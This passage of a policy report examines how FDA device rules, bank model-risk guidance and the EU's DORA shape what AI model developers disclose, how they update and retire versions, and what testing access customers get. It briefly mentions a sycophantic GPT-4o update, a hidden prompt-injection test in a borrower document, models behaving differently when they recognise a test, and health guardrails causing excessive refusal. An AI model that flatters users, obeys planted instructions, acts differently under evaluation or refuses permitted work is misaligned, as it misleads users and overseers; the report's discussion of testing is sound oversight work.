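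The definition is broad enough to cover a language model that recommends what to do for a patient. A record vendor that builds such a tool on a rented model therefore has much the same problem as the triage company, because it must describe training data it never saw. The rule does not bind the model developer. It also lets the vendor mark some facts, such as certain results from outside testing, as unavailable. This is sensible because some tests may never have taken place, but it also means that a vendor can leave such a field blank and still keep its certification.

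The rule did influence the documentation of finished health-care tools. The Coalition for Health AI designed a standard model card for these tools partly to match the source attributes. But the tool's maker usually fills in the card, and can still give little detail in the section on the underlying model.

In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the source attributes as part of a wide cut to its certification rules. Whether or not the removal has become final, the proposal weakened the requirement, because model developers would have had good reason to wait before preparing 31 answers for record vendors.

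### What developers publish anyway

Developers publish a good deal about their models without a medical regulator requiring it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 40 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't reflect only a change in companies' behaviour. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

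Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens once people use the models. A medical reviewer would want much the same information about training data and use. The largest developers clustered in the middle of the table, and the researchers think this is because they want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have no reason to lead. The FDA, writing for a different purpose, gave nearly the same explanation when it remarked on limited incentives.

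IBM's score is good evidence that disclosure is possible. IBM sells mostly to other businesses, many of them in supervised industries, so its score is consistent with customers' rules having some influence. But IBM also competes with developers whose models are better known and may be open simply to stand out, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Developers' documents cover some topics in much more detail than others, which averages hide. Large developers usually release a system card, a long report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, runs to more than a hundred pages, most of them about safety testing and the models' behaviour. Its short description of the training data names broad categories, such as public web pages up to March 2025, data from outside companies, and material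 from users who agreed to share it. A device company could copy that description into a submission, but couldn't tell from it whether the web pages included its test cases or how many of the medical texts concerned children.

Some of these documents also report health results. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 doctors. Its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released that August, reports scores on the test. The card also states that the models do not replace a medical professional and are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The scores are useful to a device company, but the company is still left to make and prove any medical claim itself.

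These health scores are the closest public equivalent to the benchmark results that the FDA would like to see in a master file, and OpenAI published them more than a year before the agency's paper. OpenAI had its own reasons to publish them, since many people ask chatbots about their health and hospitals are potential customers. Even if developers now publish more about training data, medical rules may not be the cause. A California law, AB 2013, has required developers to post summaries of their training data since January 2026, and European law also directly requires them to provide documentation.

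## Model updates: notice, frozen versions and retirement

A developer can also replace a model that is already inside a device on the market. Suppose the FDA has cleared the triage assistant after the device company tested it on 3,000 past cases. The company's software requests the model by its general name, and the developer decides which version that name refers to. If the developer switches the name to a newer version that does better on most tests, the device starts using that version without any change to the device company's code.

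On Monday the assistant behaves a little differently. The old version put the urgency level on its own line, where the fixed rule for chest pain could detect and raise it. The new version puts the level inside a sentence, so the rule misses it and doesn't raise it. The new version also agrees more readily when a nurse suggests that a patient is only anxious. Hospitals are now using a device that the company never tested and the FDA never reviewed. The clearance doesn't lapse automatically, but a maker generally needs a new one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This company doesn't know that anything has changed.

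The FDA's quality rules may not catch the problem. Lenz points out that the rules require a maker to re-verify a released device when its design changes, but that a generative device may drift without any distinct modification. The triage assistant did undergo a distinct modification, but on another firm's servers.

### Measured changes under one name

The best-known measurements of changes between model versions come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. Critics replied that the model's behavior had changed rather than its abilities. They had a point, but either kind of change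 can hurt a device company whose software has to read the output.

A more worrying case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later said that automated tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company had no pre-release test for flattery. If the developer can miss such a change in its own model, a device company testing it on a few thousand medical cases could easily miss it too.

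Customers also report smaller changes. In one thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a customer describes voice software that got worse in languages other than English, and contrasts a model's general name with its dated version. In another, a customer complains that a model changed although their settings had not. These are complaints rather than measurements, and some of the problems may have causes other than a model update.

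### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA can already approve some changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. A device maker submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises the device, the maker can later carry out the planned changes. In its final guidance, the FDA (2024) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effect on the device's benefits and risks. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, a law firm's summary, explains that the maker avoids a new submission each time it wants to modify the device significantly.

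The plan suits a company that trains its own model. The maker of a tumour detector could propose to retrain it every year on scans from new hospitals, and to release the new version only if it still finds 94% of tumours in a locked set of test images. The company can describe these steps in advance because its own engineers will carry them out.

The triage company can describe its tests, but not what the developer will change. At most, it could offer to adopt the developer's next version if that version passes, so the FDA would have to approve the tests without knowing what that version will contain. According to Hall Render, the FDA recognises that changes to generative devices may be hard to specify fully in advance. A plan also assumes that the device maker tests a change before releasing it, but a silent update reaches patients before the maker can test it.

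A plan could still work if the company could keep the old version while it tested the new one. For a rented model, that requires a frozen version and enough notice, which only the developer or a hosting company can provide.

In April 2025, CTA (2025), the consumer technology trade association, asked the FDA to clarify what it expects of devices built on other companies' foundation models. Sixteen months later, the FDA asked the industry part of the same question.

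### Detecting an update

Question 24 of the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is about model changes that the developer initiates. According to Covington, the agency asks how device makers can detect and respond to these changes, and mentions contractual arrangements and technical controls as possible answers.

Going by Hall Render's advice to companies, a contract might include control over versions, notice of updates, audit rights and a plan for incidents. Of the two answers, only a contract obliges the developer to do anything. But a small device company has little bargaining power and may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

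The simplest technical control is pinning, which means requesting a dated version of the model instead of its general name. A company can also repeat its tests. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the FDA is considering repeat benchmarking both on a schedule and after certain events, including a change to the underlying model. Testing after a model change only works if somebody tells the company about the change. Innolitics has therefore proposed rerunning a test every night, and asked the FDA in October 2024 whether that would be enough to catch a cloud supplier's unannounced update.

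A nightly test would probably catch the misplaced urgency level by Tuesday morning, but it is much less likely to catch rare faults. If an update makes the assistant underrate the urgency of one patient in a thousand, and the test uses 200 cases chosen at random from past patients, the chance that it includes no affected patients is 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 82%. Repeating the same 200 cases every night for a month doesn't improve the odds. The company would need about 3,000 cases to reduce that chance to 5%, and it would still have to notice a handful of new errors among the ordinary ones.

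The FDA also hasn't settled what the company should do after finding a change. Arnold & Porter report that the agency is considering a range of approaches, from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation is impossible for an update that has already taken effect, so unless the company could return to the old version, it would have to withdraw the assistant or leave an unauthorised one in use while the FDA reviewed it.

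### What developers and cloud platforms offer

Pinning mostly solves the problem of silent updates, but only until the developer retires the pinned version. As of November 2026, OpenAI's terms promised at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants. Previews may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic's documentation promised at least 60 days in 2025. Once a dated version shuts down, requests that worked the day before return an error, according to the consultancy Private DevOps. In an emergency department, an error is still better than an unannounced change, provided the nurses have a backup.

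The dates in OpenAI's version names make it possible to estimate how long each version lasts:

| Dated version | Notice given | Shutdown | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | April 2026 | October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | October 2026 | January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | October 2026 | January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 | 16 months |
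| GPT-5.4 nano, March 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | 12 months |

The table exaggerates the downward trend, because a recent version that OpenAI intends to keep for years can't appear in a list of retirements yet. But even the longest-lived version in the table lasted only a short time by medical standards. Hospitals often keep equipment such as infusion pumps for around ten years, and an FDA clearance has no expiry date. A device that used each version for as long as GPT-5 lasted would need seven replacements in ten years. The device would actually use each version for less time than that, since the company couldn't sell it until the company had finished testing and the FDA had finished its review.

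The notice period is also tight. The FDA aims to decide on its lighter notification within 90 days of review, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, so six months' notice would leave the triage company about three months to test a replacement and write the submission. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its terms promise six for generally available models. The terms allow a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but the retirement schedule gives no such reason. A customer complained on OpenAI's forum that the notice was shorter than promised.

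The recommended replacement can also change before a customer finishes testing it. An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the recommended replacement for GPT-5. By November, the page listed GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

A device company that has trained its own medical variant of an OpenAI model gains no extra time, because the variant shuts down when the original model does. The company may also be unable to train another, since OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs through its self-serve service in January 2027. If the assistant uses a separate model to turn the nurse's speech into text, the company has a second retirement date to track.

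Buying a model through a cloud platform can mean shorter support than buying it from the developer. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracking service, reported that Microsoft would retire standard GPT-4o deployments on 31 March 2026 and start upgrading them automatically three weeks earlier. Other types of deployment had until October. OpenAI kept GPT-4o on its own service for longer. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models for removal. Customers could run their own copies of the gpt-oss models on another server because the weights are open, but those using Claude Opus 4 could only look for another platform that still offered it.

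OpenAI has one offer that comes closer to what a device maker needs. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated computing capacity. They have to ask the sales team, and the published terms don't include a price or a maximum period. This arrangement resembles the frozen version in the invented example, which the developer found cheaper to keep for one sector than to offer to everyone.

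### Who asked for notice?

Dated versions and notice periods are changes to a developer's release process, so they would count as middle-strength spillover if sector rules had caused them. But the evidence suggests that demand from ordinary business customers did. OpenAI was already selling dated versions of GPT-4 in 2023, three years before the FDA's question. It says its notice periods give customers time to test replacements and move their software, and it applies them to every industry. Its terms mention compliance only as a reason for giving less notice.

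Customers who complain about model retirements use the models for different purposes. One forum user feared that losing an image model would spoil the look of a game, and others wanted to keep familiar synthetic voices. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT in 2025 because paying subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. The company removed the model from ordinary chats in February 2026, but customers on business and education plans, whether hospitals or advertising agencies, could use it in their custom assistants until 3 April.

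Low demand seems to hasten a model's retirement. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw one version of GPT-4o from its developer service, VentureBeat reported that relatively few customers were using it. This is a problem for device makers, who are likely to be among the last users of an old version and too few to justify keeping it available.

The public offers look much as they would if no sector regulator had written anything about AI, but sector rules may still have had some influence in private. Bank supervisors expected banks to validate their models long before language models existed, so banks had reason to ask for stable versions from the start, and some of the customers with dedicated capacity may well be banks or hospitals.

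### Keeping the flaws too

A frozen version keeps behaving as it did when the company tested it, including its faults. In August 2025 OpenAI scored its models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). A triage company that had frozen that version of GPT-4o would have kept the model that was more likely to agree with a suggestion that a patient was only anxious.

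CTA made the industry's version of this argument in a letter to the FDA, warning that rules designed for physical devices could force generative AI into a fixed form and delay rapid safety updates. Its members would save money if the FDA asked for fewer reviews, but the argument is sound. A company can often repair one fault in ordinary software and leave nearly everything else unchanged. Retraining a model to remove one fault can alter its answers to unrelated questions, so a device company that accepts the repair also risks new faults.

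An update that improves a model for the public can make it worse for use in a medical device. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 additional guardrails to detect potential health concerns. These may be wise in a general chatbot, but every conversation with a triage assistant is about a health concern, and a more cautious model might refuse to answer a question that the nurse needs to ask. According to Innolitics, the benchmarks the FDA is considering would count excessive refusal as a failure.

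The device company can reduce the conflict by running the new version alongside the old one on real cases, without showing nurses its answers, and switching only when the results are good enough. Until then, it can add a rule to the surrounding software to cover a known fault. Both measures depend on the old version staying available. If OpenAI found a fault serious enough to use its safety exception, it could retire the version on short notice, and hospitals might lose the assistant before anyone had tested a replacement.

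## Access for testing: what banks must validate and what they can see

A customer that wants to test a model depends on how much of it the developer lets outsiders see. Banks have faced this problem for decades because they buy credit scores and risk models from outside suppliers. Since 2011, US supervisors have had written guidance on how a bank should check a model that someone else built.

Suppose a large bank rents a language model to draft credit memos. In a credit memo, a loan officer explains to the colleagues who approve loans what the borrower wants the money for, whether the borrower's income covers the repayments, and what could go wrong. The bank's software sends the model the borrower's accounts and a template, and the officer corrects the model's draft.

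### Validating the memo writer

Model validation is an independent check that a model performs as expected for its intended use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US banking agencies issued in April 2026, lists its components as conceptual soundness, outcome analysis and ongoing monitoring. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. The guidance excludes generative AI, but bank validators know these methods because the 2011 version had much the same parts.

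To judge conceptual soundness, validators examine a model's design, assumptions and choice of data. For a traditional model that estimates the chance of default from a borrower's debt and cash flow, they can read the formula, ask why debt carries the weight it does, and check whether the loans used to develop the formula resemble the bank's own. With the memo writer, they can examine only the bank's part of the system, such as the prompt and the template. Only the developer knows what it trained the model on and what behaviour it rewarded.

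The agencies accept that checking the theory isn't always practical, and mention interpretability measures or comparison with other models as alternatives. The bank can compare models through the interface, for example by giving three developers' models the same 200 borrowers and having credit officers mark the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. But this shows only which of the three is best, and all three may miss the same things if their developers trained them on similar text. Many interpretability measures need access to the model's internals, which the bank doesn't have.

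Outcome analysis compares a model's output with what happened in the world. Validators can easily check some parts of a memo without knowing how the model works inside. For example, if a borrower earns $1.2 million a year before debt payments of $1 million, its income covers the payments 1.2 times, and a draft that gives 1.5 is wrong. If validators check 500 drafts and find no invented figures, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of drafts contain one, provided the test files resemble future ones. A bank that writes 20,000 memos a year could still have up to 120 with an invented figure.

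It is harder to check whether the memo identified the risk that mattered. The bank could run the model on loans from 2022 and see whether the drafts flagged borrowers who later defaulted. But the model's training data may include reports of those bankruptcies, just as the triage assistant's may include published case reports. This is less likely for a local plumbing firm than for a company that newspapers write about. To rule it out, the validators need to know what was in the training data, or use loans whose outcomes came after the data ends. Business loans can take years to go bad, though, and GPT-5 lasted only about 16 months, so the developer may retire the model before the bank has its results.

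A bank can do most ongoing monitoring through the interface, as long as it can keep using a specific dated version of the model. It can rerun its tests and record how heavily loan officers rewrite the drafts. Fewer corrections may mean that the drafts have improved or that officers have stopped reading them properly, so the bank should interpret that record with care.

Effective challenge works only within the bank. Validators can have the prompt rewritten, limit the model to small loans or stop the project, but no one at the bank, however senior, can get the developer to retrain the model.

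### What more access would add

Every paying customer gets the interface. Some customers and outside testers get deeper access, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights.

| Access | What the bank receives | What its validators could do |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The model's drafts | Check figures, repeat the same file, change one detail and compare |
| Deeper access | Fuller records of the model's reasoning, the developer's logs, or a version without filters | Find out whether a missing paragraph is due to the model or to a filter |
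| Weights | The model itself, on servers the bank controls | Study its internal activity, retrain it to see how its behaviour shifts, keep it unchanged |

Validators can run some useful tests through the interface. To test for discrimination, they can change the business owner's name, keep the accounts the same, and see whether the draft's wording becomes more cautious. They can also hide an instruction in a borrower's document, such as "call the company low-risk" in white text, and check whether the model follows it when writing the memo.

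However, testing a model through its interface is a poor way to find the causes of its failures. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes this argument and adds that testers with access to internals can search for failures more efficiently. If the memo writer is too generous to property developers, validators can measure the problem in the files they test. But they will struggle to predict where else it will appear without knowing whether it comes from the training data, the ratings used in training or something in the prompt. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in real use, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal that.

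A version without filters would help with a narrower problem. Suppose the model drafts a memo about a borrower with links to a company under sanctions, and the developer's filter blocks the passage about those links because it resembles a request for help with evading sanctions. The bank sees a memo with no warning. If the unfiltered version includes the warning, the bank knows the model can spot the risk, and the bank can ask the developer to adjust the filter for its account.

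Even with access to the model's weights, a bank could not tell what was in the training data, so it would still need the developer's records to assess that part of conceptual soundness.

### What developers' terms allow

Standard terms give a bank little more than access to the model's interface. In 2025 OpenAI's business terms barred customers from trying to extract the model or discover its underlying components, and Anthropic's commercial terms barred reverse engineering. A validator can clearly check draft memos, but might breach these terms by trying to get the model to reproduce training text to see whether it had memorised the bank's test cases.

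Both companies also share independent security audit reports with business customers. These reports help a bank's supplier-management team, which has to know how the developer protects clients' data, but they don't cover how well the model writes about borrowers.

Banks can negotiate for some deeper access. Anthropic normally gave customers a summary of its Claude 4 models' reasoning, and invited those who needed the full text to contact its sales team. A large bank has a better chance of getting such access than a small one. Logs are easier to get, since the bank can store its own prompts and drafts. But if the bank has asked the developer to keep no copies for confidentiality reasons, the developer will have little to show it after an incident.

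Developers have given government testers much more access than they give banks. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute models with safeguards removed so the institute could look for ways to misuse them. The obstacle to giving banks the same access is therefore not mainly technical. The institute is one trusted body testing for threats to the public, whereas giving such models to hundreds of banks would create hundreds of places from which one could leak.

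Developers of closed models don't normally give customers the weights, so a bank that wants them has to choose an open model. Supervisors may have made some open models less attractive. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that US regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology. That would include Kimi K3. A bank that wants to avoid the question can still download an American model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

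### The US guidance of 17 April 2026

SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on these questions for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 said that banks should require vendors to provide evidence of how they developed a model, and that vendors should supply test results and state the model's limitations. If a vendor would not show its code, the bank could rely more on benchmarking and on varying the inputs to see how the output changed.

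On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced this letter with SR 26-2, and the other two agencies adopted the same text. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's examination booklet on the subject.

Under SR 26-2, sound practice includes understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance. The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methods it would have for its own model. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the principles apply even then. But one change from 2011 is important for suppliers. Supervisors said then that a bank should require evidence from its vendor, and a bank could quote that sentence in a negotiation. Now a bank only has to develop an understanding, which it can try to do without the vendor's help.

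The agencies also wrote that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they left open the possibility of action over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank whose models caused it to break lending law could therefore still face action, but one that never asked its vendor about development data probably wouldn't.

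Another footnote excludes both generative AI and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks by itself), which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", so none of the vendor section applies to the memo writer.

The exclusion may have changed less than it appears to. SR 26-2 defines a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", and SR 11-7 used a similar definition, so a bank could have argued before April 2026 that software which writes prose was not a model. The footnote's exclusion matters more for a language model that gives each borrower a risk score, because the score is a quantitative estimate and the language model would otherwise fit the definition.

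When the agencies issued the guidance, they said they planned to publish a request for information on model risk "in the near future", focusing particularly on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, read this as recognition that neither the old guidance nor the new one addresses the risks of these systems. Nearly eight months after issuing the guidance, the agencies do not appear to have published the request. The OCC's announcement doesn't mention questions about model suppliers, so it is unclear whether the agencies will ask what developers disclose or what access banks need for testing.

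### Britain and Singapore include language models

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety and soundness, takes a broader view of what a model is. Its model risk principles took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The principles cover methods with qualitative as well as quantitative output and have no exception for generative AI, so a tool that drafts memos can fall within them. A bank that uses a vendor's model should satisfy itself that the validation meets the bank's own standards, and should check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant to its business. It must also make a senior manager responsible for model risk, which gives that person a reason to be concerned if a vendor won't answer the bank's questions.

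These are supervisory expectations rather than detailed rules. If the developer won't provide evidence, they allow the bank to restrict the model's use or add human review instead. Either would be enough for the bank to keep using the memo writer.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions the authority supervises and explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would have twelve months to adapt once the authority issued the final version. In a December 2024 review of banks, the authority described how some ran their own additional tests to compensate for what third-party suppliers didn't tell them. Such testing is good practice, but it also lets developers withhold information without losing banks as customers.

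Foreign rules can still affect what American banks ask for. Several large US banks have British subsidiaries, and a bank that must question a developer to meet British rules can also use the answers in its US operations.

### What banks say they know

The best survey evidence comes from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms about AI in 2024. Of these, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The authorities attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than their own. A third of the AI uses firms reported came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022.

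The survey measured firms' own view of their understanding, not their access. A bank could have excellent documents and still find a language model hard to understand, or be confident because it had never asked a difficult question. The firms also answered soon after the British principles took effect, so the results can't show whether the principles helped.

American figures are less useful on this point because they concern banks' internal preparations rather than what their suppliers let them see. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey of 230 US banking professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer. Asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, 34% chose procedures for shutting a model down and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline's 72% is the sum of those answers, so it doesn't show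 that 72% of banks lack shutdown procedures or failure reporting.

In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report on managing third-party risk, several bank trade groups describe service providers as growing in market power and complexity. Even so, they don't want a major revision of the agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties, which they call a strong foundation. Banks would like suppliers to cooperate, but they have reason to be wary of a stricter rule because their own examiners would apply it to them.

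### Do examiners' questions replace the guidance?

The banking industry had wanted something like the April footnote, which one might expect to have weakened banks' demands on model developers. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House's science office that clarifying the old guidance would reduce barriers to AI adoption, though it considered the guidance effective. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models, but that the risk lies in not replacing it.

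The same piece predicts that examiners will keep asking about AI anyway. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being labelled guidance. Banks are used to treating supervisors' suggestions as instructions and may be slow to stop. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) also argues that banks must deal with the risks whether or not definitive guidance exists.

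US bank examiners kept asking how banks make sure that AI vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own governance and security standards, according to The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story from June 2026. They also asked about shutdown controls and whether a bank could leave a vendor after a safety breach. According to the version in The Daily Record (2026), one source said that AI came up in every bank examination, though regulators weren't yet being prescriptive. In September, the state supervisors' umbrella group gave examiners a list of AI questions to ask and documents to request, according to American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

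In November the OCC partly filled the gap left in April with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin introducing a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary AI tools too. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems outside SR 26-2, and its sixteen components include testing and vendor risk. Examiners should focus on uses where failure would do the most damage, so a tool that drafts memos for a loan officer to check would probably get less scrutiny than an agent that can move money.

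Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some model-risk principles may still be useful for these systems, with adjustments for third-party or continuously changing models. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and didn't intend it to create enforceable standards. Banks' lawyers will still read the framework because it is a good guide to what an examiner might ask.

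Examiners have also lost some of their ability to insist on a good answer. In August the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a joint rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", which are supervisors' formal demands for correction. The rule affects the exception in SR 26-2, because unsafe or unsound practices are one of the few grounds on which supervisors can still act over poor model management. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* that the head of the OCC is also capping the number of days examiners can spend at a bank. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress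 that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have also asked Congress for a tougher approach.

The content of the questions matters at least as much as their force. The bank can satisfy an examiner about shutdown controls by showing that its software can stop sending requests to the model. It can answer a question about leaving a vendor by naming another vendor, and many questions about a vendor's security by producing an audit report that the developer already shares with business customers. None of these answers requires the developer to open its model to new tests or describe its training data, so the questions are likely to produce, at most, the weakest form of spillover.

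The exclusion therefore probably did little to reduce pressure over contracts and security, where examiners are still active and the 2023 third-party guidance still applies, but it did more to weaken demand for evidence about the model itself. SR 11-7 gave a bank at least an arguable basis for telling a developer that supervisors expected the bank to obtain development evidence and test results. A US bank can still ask what data its memo-writing tool was trained on, but the developer can now reply that the agencies' model guidance doesn't cover the product.

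## Direct oversight of technology suppliers in finance

When a bank asks a model developer for evidence, its only leverage is that the developer may want its business. European and British financial authorities, however, can designate a supplier as critical when many financial firms depend on it, and then question and inspect the supplier themselves.

The most detailed rules of this kind are in the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The act sets out what financial firms must put in their contracts with technology suppliers and gives EU authorities powers over the most important suppliers.

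### Contract terms under DORA

Suppose a European bank rents the same model as the bank with the memo writer. DORA covers ongoing digital services, including rented models, so the bank needs a written contract that states where the supplier processes data, how the bank would get its data back if the supplier failed, and how either side can end the arrangement. The supplier must also promise to help after an incident and to cooperate with the bank's supervisors.

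The contract must include additional terms if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Screening payments for fraud probably qualifies, but drafting memos might not, since loan officers can still write them by hand. For a fraud model, the contract must give the bank, its chosen auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must also take part in security tests in which hired hackers attack the bank's live systems, and must keep the service running for a transition period if the bank leaves.

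A European bank is in a stronger position than an American one because it can tell a developer that it is not allowed to sign a contract without these terms. US guidance lets a bank note what is missing and work around it.

It is less clear what an audit right would let the bank see. The right is "unrestricted", which might include the training data, but it is part of a right to monitor the supplier's performance, and a developer could argue that its training records have nothing to do with the performance of the service. The developer could also offer an outside auditor's report instead, because DORA allows other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights.

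The clause on service levels looks more promising. For a critical function, the contract must set precise performance targets, and the supplier must warn the bank of anything that might materially affect its ability to meet them. Technology contracts usually set targets for things like uptime, and an update that makes the model miss more fraud wouldn't breach an uptime target. If the bank instead negotiated a target of catching 95% of the fraudulent payments in a fixed test set, the developer would have to warn it about an update that might push the model below 95%. DORA doesn't oblige the bank to ask for such a target, and a developer would be reluctant to agree to one.

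The transition period has a similar gap. It helps a bank that is leaving a supplier, but it may not help when a developer retires one version of a model and offers the next, because the developer can say that the service never stopped.

### Who counts as critical

The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities, decide which suppliers are critical. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets the thresholds. In at least one category of financial firm, the supplier must support critical functions at 10% or more of the firms, and the firms it serves must hold 10% or more of the category's assets. Its customers must include systemically important institutions. At least 10% of the firms in a category must either have no alternative supplier with enough capacity or find it very difficult to move to one. The authorities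 then assess the suppliers that pass on more qualitative grounds, including how much harm would result if the service stopped.

Suppose a category contains 4,000 banks, and a developer's model supports critical functions at 600 of them, which hold 40% of the category's assets. The developer easily passes the size tests. But if only 120 of those banks (3% of the category) would find it hard to switch to a rival's model, and the rivals have enough capacity, the developer would not be designated.

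Easy switching also gives customers bargaining power. Direct oversight therefore becomes possible at about the point where customers can no longer credibly threaten to leave, which makes it useful when commercial pressure weakens. Developers could reach that point as banks build more on their models, because a bank can replace a chatbot in an afternoon but may need months to retest a set of agents that it has adapted to one model's behavior.

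The authorities also assess subcontractors, so a developer can qualify for direct oversight even if banks use its model through a cloud platform or fraud-detection software. But the authorities rely mainly on registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. A model built into another company's product may be hard to find in them.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), the first under DORA, names 19 critical providers. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Irish company, IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg, along with telecoms and data-centre companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM all train general-purpose models, so in a sense the list includes some developers, but banks depended on them for computing and IT services long before they used language models. If a bank uses Claude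 through Amazon's cloud, the regime covers Amazon but not Anthropic, which trained Claude.

Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) covers a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, where officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for direct oversight in future. Marc Andries, who jointly directs the oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The conference ended without a new designation, and there is no timetable.

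A supplier can apply for designation rather than wait to be designated, according to *DORA oversight*, a European Banking Authority web page. It must still meet the criteria and pay a €50,000 fee, and can expect an answer within six months.

Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's commentary, suggests one reason a company might ask to be supervised. A designated supplier can argue that official oversight already gives its customers some assurance, and try to fit the customers' own controls around that oversight. A developer that expects audits from a hundred banks might welcome supervision by one team of officials if it replaced some of those audits. The banks would formally keep their audit rights but might find them harder to use, so direct oversight could weaken the older method of regulating suppliers through their customers.

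### What the overseers can and can't enforce

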